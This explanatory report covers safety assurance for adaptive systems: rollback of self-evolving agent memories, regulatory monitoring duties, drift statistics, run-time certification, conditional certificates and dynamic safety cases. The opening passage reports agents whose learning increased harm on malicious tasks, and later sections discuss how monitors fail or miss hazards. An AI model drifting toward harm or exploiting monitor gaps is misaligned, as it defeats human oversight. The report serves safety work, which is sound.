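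Developers can save a snapshot of an agent's skills after each change and return to an earlier one if needed. The agent in *MemSkill* (2026) reverts when a new set of skills performs worse than the best earlier set. Snapshots also help when new memories displace useful old ones and the agent gets worse at tasks it had mastered, a problem described in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026). But performance alone is a poor guide to when safety requires a rollback. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Developers therefore also need to run safety tests on each snapshot. *MemEvoBench* (2026) offers a design for such tests, in which each answer becomes a new memory over three rounds and simulated users may reward risky shortcuts.

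When behaviour changes, someone has to find the memory responsible. Reading the memories may not be enough, since one that looks harmless can have harmful effects. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes estimating, while the agent runs, how much each retrieved memory contributed to the change.

Separate memories also make detection slower. Suppose a company runs 500 agents and checks 20 tasks from each one every week, or 10,000 tasks in total. If one agent's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the company needs about 19 weeks to collect the 383 cases from that agent needed to detect the change. The other 499 agents have different memories, so their results are weak evidence about it.

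### Who must monitor and who must act

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This duty applies whether or not the system's weights change, and the monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

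The rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4) is narrower, because it covers only systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. An agent that learns from its own notes plausibly falls under it, even if its weights are fixed. A fixed sepsis model probably does not, although its alerts distort the records that the manufacturer may use to train the next version. A careful provider would address that loop anyway, because Article 72 requires meaningful performance data.

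The organisation that uses the system must also monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that no longer complies, and generally has to report a serious incident within 15 days, though AI in medical devices mostly follows the reporting rules of device law. In practice, these duties begin with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028.

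American device law concentrates on individual events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. A fall in sensitivity from 92% to 88% may not produce any event that somebody recognises as reportable. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA encouraged manufacturers to plan for performance monitoring, and in September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Neither document creates a general duty to look for drift, although the agency can require monitoring for particular devices.

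Under either system, the manufacturer can change the model, but the hospital usually holds the patient outcomes that would show a change is needed. A contract should therefore specify which data the hospital sends back, how soon, and who may switch the model off.

The alarm limits also need to be further apart than the measurement error. In a trial on public sepsis data, *AEGIS* required clinical review if sensitivity fell below 66% and rejection if it fell below 65%. The test set contained 4,067 patients. If about 300 of them had sepsis, the 95% margin of error on sensitivity would be about five percentage points, so sampling error could easily change the outcome from review to rejection, or the reverse.

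Acting before a fault is corrected can matter more than correcting it quickly. Suppose a hospital's model makes 1,000 decisions a week and its error rate rises from 5% to 8%, adding 30 errors a week. If detection takes four weeks and correction another eight, the fault causes about 360 extra errors. If the hospital stops using the model as soon as the alarm sounds, the fault causes about 120. Stopping is worthwhile only if staff can do the job at least as well without the model, so the hospital has to practise working without it before an alarm occurs.

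## Dividing the safety case between deployment and service

Some of the evidence that an adaptive system is safe is available before deployment, and the rest can come only from service. If a safety case mixes the two, readers can easily mistake an expectation about next year's data for a finding. The developer can prevent this by sorting the claims into three kinds and recording who owns each claim, what would reopen it and what happens then.

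### Three kinds of claim

A settled claim rests entirely on evidence from before deployment. A watched claim also has such evidence, but it depends on an assumption that could stop being true, so somebody has to keep checking the assumption. An open claim has to wait for service data. For an aircraft fuel gauge, the three might look like this:

| | Settled | Watched | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | With working sensors and standard fuel, the reading is within 1.5% of a full tank | The reading stays that accurate in service, because airports supply standard fuel | Errors above 5% occur less than once in 10,000 flight hours |
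| Evidence | Tests and a proof | The same, plus evidence that the fuel check works | None yet, only a plan for collecting it |
| Owner | The manufacturer | The manufacturer for the argument, the airline for the check | A named engineer at the manufacturer, with a right to the airline's data |
| Reopened by | A design change, or one error above 1.5% under the stated conditions | A failed check, or one that nobody carried out | An error above 5%, or a missed deadline |
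| Action | Restrict or withdraw the version and redo the proof | Use the fallback and find out what changed | Keep the interim protection and investigate |

The open claim needs interim protection because the aircraft will fly before anyone knows whether the claim is true. By the 3/N rule, the manufacturer needs 30,000 flight hours without an error above 5%, which ten aircraft flying 250 hours a month each would collect in a year. Until then, the airline could carry enough extra fuel to cover a larger error. It would keep carrying that fuel if the data have not arrived by the deadline.

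To decide whether a claim should be verified before deployment or assured in service, the developer can ask what might make it false after release and whether anyone would notice in time to prevent harm. If nobody would, the developer has to verify the claim before deployment or change the design. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, gives an example from a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. A unit that supplied motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software was designed on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. A monitor could not have checked the assumption directly, because systems cannot always detect which of their components are faulty.

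Reopening one claim can reopen others. If the gauge's error bound rises from 1.5% to 3%, the fuel reserve and the low-fuel warning both need to be rechecked. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect" and says that standards require revision but offer little advice on how to do it. The developer can at least record how the claims depend on each other before any of them fails.

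### One fuel gauge, four timings

Suppose the gauge uses the neural network described earlier. Flow meters at the engines provide a second estimate, the fuel loaded minus the fuel burned. In the last row of the table, the gauge also adapts in flight by learning a correction factor from the flow meters.

| When the gauge adapts | Verified beforehand | Watched in service | What stops normal operation |
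|---|---|---|---|
| During design | Accuracy across all inputs; disabled updating; response to broken sensors | Fuel type; agreement with the flow meters | Disagreement above a limit: the crew assumes the lower figure, and staff measure the tank before the next flight |
| During certification | The same claims, shown again for the frozen version on fresh data | The same, plus a match between installed and approved weights | As above; if the weights do not match, the aircraft stays on the ground |
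| Between releases | The same claims for every version; limits set against the original; a way to restore the old version | The same, plus errors for each version | As above; if a version's errors exceed the limit, the fleet returns to the previous one |
| In flight | Limits on the correction; convergence; the monitor and the fixed calibration used as a fallback | Accuracy of the current correction; agreement with the fuel truck's meter | A correction at its limit or a disagreement at refuelling: the gauge returns to its fixed calibration and the airline adds reserve fuel |

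Of the claims in the safety case, the accuracy claim shifts the most from deployment to service. The manufacturer can verify accuracy before deployment, once for a fixed design and again for each new release. If the gauge adapts in flight, however, its accuracy must be monitored in service, because the correction in use did not exist at approval. The manufacturer can still establish before deployment how much damage a bad correction could do.

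For example, suppose that differences between fuels shift the reading by up to 2% either way, and that the correction factor can range from 0.98 to 1.02. Without a correction, the gauge is wrong by at most about 3.5% of a full tank, with 1.5% from the network and 2% from the fuel. An adaptive gauge that has learned the right factor reduces this maximum to about 1.5%, but one that has learned the opposite correction can be wrong by up to 5.6%. Adaptation therefore improves the usual accuracy but raises the maximum error that can be guaranteed before deployment, from 350 kg to 560 kg on a 10,000 kg tank.

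The independent check has to change as well. Flow meters are a good check on a fixed gauge but a poor one on a gauge that learns from them. Suppose the aircraft takes off with 10,000 kg and burns 5,000 kg, but the meters read 2% low and record 4,900 kg. The second estimate of the remaining fuel is then 100 kg too high. The gauge will learn to read too high as well, and the two will agree, so the check will miss the error. This is why the last row uses the fuel truck's meter.

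Other claims do not depend on when the gauge learns, such as how dangerous a wrong reading is and what the crew should do when the display goes blank. The manufacturer has to settle these before the first flight in all four cases.

### Rushby's run-time certification

In 2007, Rushby proposed completing part of certification while the system runs, which he called "just-in-time certification". *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) summarises the reasoning. If a system's behaviour were fixed, an assessor would compare it with a set of safety requirements. If software can make that comparison, it can do so when the system is about to adopt a new behaviour. The software then has to check only that behaviour instead of every behaviour the system might have adopted.

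Engineers still have to write the requirements in a formal language before deployment. A tool turns them into a monitor that blocks any behaviour that would break them. The method suits software that configures itself when someone installs it. An aircraft computer might divide its memory among programs in thousands of ways, but each aircraft uses only one. Checking that one as it loads is much easier than testing them all in advance. Only calculations can move to run time, so an assessor must judge before deployment whether the requirements are the right ones.

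In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby added that the safety case itself should supply the properties to monitor. Rushby writes a claim in the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C,

which means that the claim C follows from the design S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Every assumption on the left is a candidate for monitoring. So is the claim itself.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows why the source of the properties matters. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and both had known faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. The backup did not take over because the computers had not both reported failure.

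Rushby argues that monitoring the computers' detailed requirements would not have revealed the problem, because those requirements were wrong. Monitoring for a minimum fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines could have caught it, as could checking that the pumps ran at least once an hour. The pump rule needs a deadline because no monitor can detect a violation of "the pumps will run eventually".

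Rushby did not want run-time checks to replace assurance before deployment. In his 2009 slides, he asked for strong evidence about any controller that adapts all the time, such as a proof that it is safe whatever values it learns. A controller that adapts only when the aircraft would otherwise be lost might be held to a lower standard, but the monitor that activates it would then need extremely strong evidence.

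### Conditional safety certificates

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, leave less for the running system to work out. *ConSerts*, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains that the certificates are meant for machines that connect to one another in use. A manufacturer can hardly finish a safety case for a combination of machines that does not exist yet.

A ConSert lists several safety guarantees for a machine, from strongest to weakest, with the conditions for each. Some conditions are demands, which are guarantees that another machine must provide, and others are facts that the machine can check for itself, such as its location. Safety experts examine the whole certificate before deployment. In operation, each condition is either true or false, and software combines them with "and" and "or" to find the strongest guarantee that currently holds. Schneider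 and Trapp describe how to write these certificates and turn them into models that the machine can evaluate.

One worked example is a baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two machines may come from different manufacturers. The baler's certificate includes three modes: full automation everywhere, full automation in certain areas, and a limited mode without automatic steering. Full automation near houses requires a stronger guarantee from the tractor, because a tractor that starts moving by itself is more dangerous there than in an empty field. When the farmer connects the machines, the software compares the tractor's guarantees with the baler's demands and selects a mode.

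Under the same scheme, the fuel gauge could guarantee an error below 2% if its correction has settled and agrees with the last refuelling, and below 3.5% when it uses its fixed calibration. If the flight-planning software receives only the weaker guarantee, it adds 150 kg of fuel for a 10,000 kg tank.

A ConSert can only choose among guarantees that somebody wrote and examined earlier, so it adds flexibility without covering new kinds of hazard. It also requires manufacturers to use the same precise definitions. If one maker counts a tractor moving at 0.3 km/h as standing still and another does not, the software may match a demand with a guarantee that does not meet it.

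### Dynamic safety cases

In a dynamic safety case, the argument can change during service. Denney, Pai and Habli set out the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney describes a safety case as "an active document you use to govern your activities". Some fields already require safety cases to be kept up to date. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Cases* (2023), for instance, requires project teams to maintain one throughout a product's life. The newer part of the proposal is to connect individual claims directly to measurements from service.

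Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, make that connection with safety indicators. An indicator has a quantity to measure, a threshold, and the amount of operation over which to count. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to taxi autonomously. If the target is one sideways runway overrun per million taxi operations, the indicator is "at most one overrun in a million operations". Other indicators cover the protections against an overrun, such as switching off the network when it becomes unreliable.

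The purpose is to detect "practical drift", in which operators gradually use up a system's safety margins without noticing. An airport might want aircraft to leave the runway faster, so the operator lets them stray a little further from the centre line in good weather. Nothing goes wrong, and the operator relaxes another limit. The changes seem safer with each uneventful month, although the risk is now higher than the regulator approved.

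The overrun indicator alone would detect this poorly. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each with eight taxi operations a day, takes 250 days to complete a million operations. If the true risk has doubled, there is a 41% chance of seeing no more than one overrun in that time. If the risk has not changed, there is a 26% chance of seeing two or more and raising a false alarm. Failures of the individual protections are more frequent, so they can give an earlier warning if the model connecting them to overruns is right.

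Denney and Pai also show how to set an indicator for one scenario. If a tenth of operations take place on wet runways at dusk, they count overruns in 100,000 such operations instead of in a million of all kinds. A developer who did this for ten equally common scenarios could meet every limit and still have ten overruns per million operations, ten times the overall target. An assessor should therefore add up the scenario limits and compare the total with the overall target.

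### Fixed approval or continuing assurance

A regulator who requires a fixed design knows exactly what she is approving. Independent reviewers can examine the design before anyone depends on it, and the manufacturer has a strong reason to answer their questions because it cannot sell the product until they are satisfied. Once hundreds of aircraft are flying, grounding them over a doubtful indicator is far more expensive than delaying their approval would have been. Allowing the argument to be updated later can also become an excuse for accepting a weak one now. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that an argument needing an update after operation was invalid to begin with. The manufacturer can still improve a fixed design by submitting a new version.

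Supporters of continuing assurance can reply that even a fixed design may drift, for instance when the fuel changes. Some questions are also easier to answer in operation. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, note that many variables unknown during development have definite values at run time, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check. Some changes are also too urgent to leave for the next release, as when an aircraft loses part of its tail and must adapt in flight. *Holistic Assurance Case for System-of-Systems* even calls continuous validation essential for the risk-based approval of learning systems.

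The two positions are closer than they sound. Rushby keeps the assurance before deployment, and a sensible advocate of fixed designs still wants somebody to monitor them. The positions differ on whether a system may start operating while a claim needed for safety depends on checks that haven't been done yet.

How much can be verified before deployment depends partly on whether engineers can foresee the hazards. Eder and colleagues examined ISO/TS 15066, then a forthcoming specification for robots that work beside people. It was based on the assumption that engineers can predict and counter every hazardous condition before deployment. That assumption is hard to maintain for a robot that learns new tasks from its user. Even if the user demonstrates a task safely, the robot may not perform it safely. In one experiment, a robot learned from a person how to swing up a pendulum, but its hand moved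 quite differently from the teacher's because it gripped the pendulum in another way.

However, a monitor also checks only what somebody thought of, so unforeseen hazards do not automatically favour continuing assurance. Rushby's partial remedy is to record how the software behaves during testing and raise an alarm when it later behaves differently. The alarm may mean a fault or just an untested situation, so he suggests that logging it may be the best response. An automatic reaction can make matters worse. In May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were recovering from a violent upset when the display system classified the aircraft's roll rate of over 40° a second as implausible and reset itself, leaving them without instruments.

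The parties also differ over how far to trust the checks. Rushby's slides include a formula for the risk of a monitor that activates an adaptive mode. The part due to needless activation is at most

(1 − f) × c₂ × P,

where f is the share of flights that need the mode, c₂ is the cost of activating it needlessly, and P is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could do so. Suppose that one flight in ten million needs the mode and that one needless activation in ten destroys the aircraft. The mode can save at most 10⁻⁷ aircraft per flight. To be sure from this formula that it does not destroy more than it saves, the assessor needs P to be below 10⁻⁶, and nobody can justify that much confidence in a piece of software.

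This bound is strict because it assumes a flawed monitor activates the mode on every flight. If tests show that even a flawed monitor would do so at most once in 10,000 flights, P can be as high as 1%. The tests would take about 30,000 flights without a false activation. They would not help if the safety case specified the wrong property to monitor, which Rushby considered the most likely flaw. He noted that John Knight of the University of Virginia had found flaws in several example safety cases.

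Responsibility is the hardest matter to settle by analysis. With a fixed design, the manufacturer is responsible for the approved version and the operator for using it as instructed. After adaptation, the system may be using parameters that nobody chose. The baler example assumes an industry convention that makes the maker of the controlling application responsible for the whole combination. A similar rule would work for the fuel gauge. The manufacturer has claimed that any correction between 0.98 and 1.02 is tolerable, so it should be responsible for what happens inside those limits. The airline should be responsible for skipped refuelling checks. The gauge must log its corrections, or nobody will be able to tell after an accident whether the manufacturer or the airline failed. A safety case can assign these duties but not legal liability.

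For many functions, the choice depends on how quickly operating conditions change. The fuel gauge probably does not need to learn in flight. If fuels differ from airport to airport, an extra sensor could measure the relevant property and fixed software could correct for it, so the accuracy claim would stay settled. A controller for damaged aircraft has no such alternative, so the case for continuing assurance is much stronger.

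### What has been tried

No published trial appears to have tested whether continuously updating a safety case for a learning system in regular service improves safety, though the closest work has tested parts of the idea.

Denney and Pai use illustrative figures in their 2024 paper and describe the implementation in AdvoCATE, their software for building safety cases, as preliminary. The paper focuses on measuring how much the risk has changed. Further work is needed on deciding which protections an operator may safely relax and how to revise the system and its argument together. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center have also demonstrated a safety case connected to live data from a ground control system, in a project called Troupe.

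*Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach* reports that some of NASA's safety cases passed the aviation regulator's scrutiny and led to approval for flight. This is good evidence that a regulator will accept an explicit argument, but not that it would let the argument change automatically afterwards.

*A Learning Approach to Enhance Assurances for Real-Time Self-Adaptive Systems* (Rodrigues, Caldas and colleagues, 2018) combines evidence from before and during operation in a simulated network of body sensors. The network adjusts how often it takes measurements and must detect a medical emergency within 250 milliseconds. The researchers first verified a model of its timing, then searched the simulation data for conditions that threatened the deadlines. If the results suggest a new adaptation rule, engineers revise the model and verify it again. The researchers called their results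 promising, but the study did not involve patients or require a regulator to accept the revised evidence.

ConSerts have come somewhat closer to practical use. Their developers say they have won acceptance in industrial applications involving independent certification bodies, which is encouraging but doesn't measure safety. In 2018, the automated baling systems on sale still worked only for particular pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* introduces a book written for practitioners because earlier descriptions of ConSerts were mainly in scientific publications.

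Other work remains at the design stage. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* proposes dividing a dynamic safety case into modules so that the case can be reassembled and assessed automatically when the system reconfigures itself. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, on robots that share a workspace with people, says practical applications "remain scarce" and offers argument patterns to build on. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed combining different kinds of evidence and certifying a system throughout its life as research challenges.

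There is also less evidence for ordinary safety cases than their wide use suggests. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with explicit theories of argument and plausible, common-sense reasoning. Neither shows how many accidents safety cases prevent.

Researchers could run a useful trial without waiting for an accident. They could replay several years of fleet data containing 20 known changes, such as a new fuel or a badly calibrated sensor, to two groups of engineers, one using a conventional safety case and the other a dynamic one. They could then compare how many of the affected claims each group reopened, how long it took, and how often it reopened a claim that was still sound.
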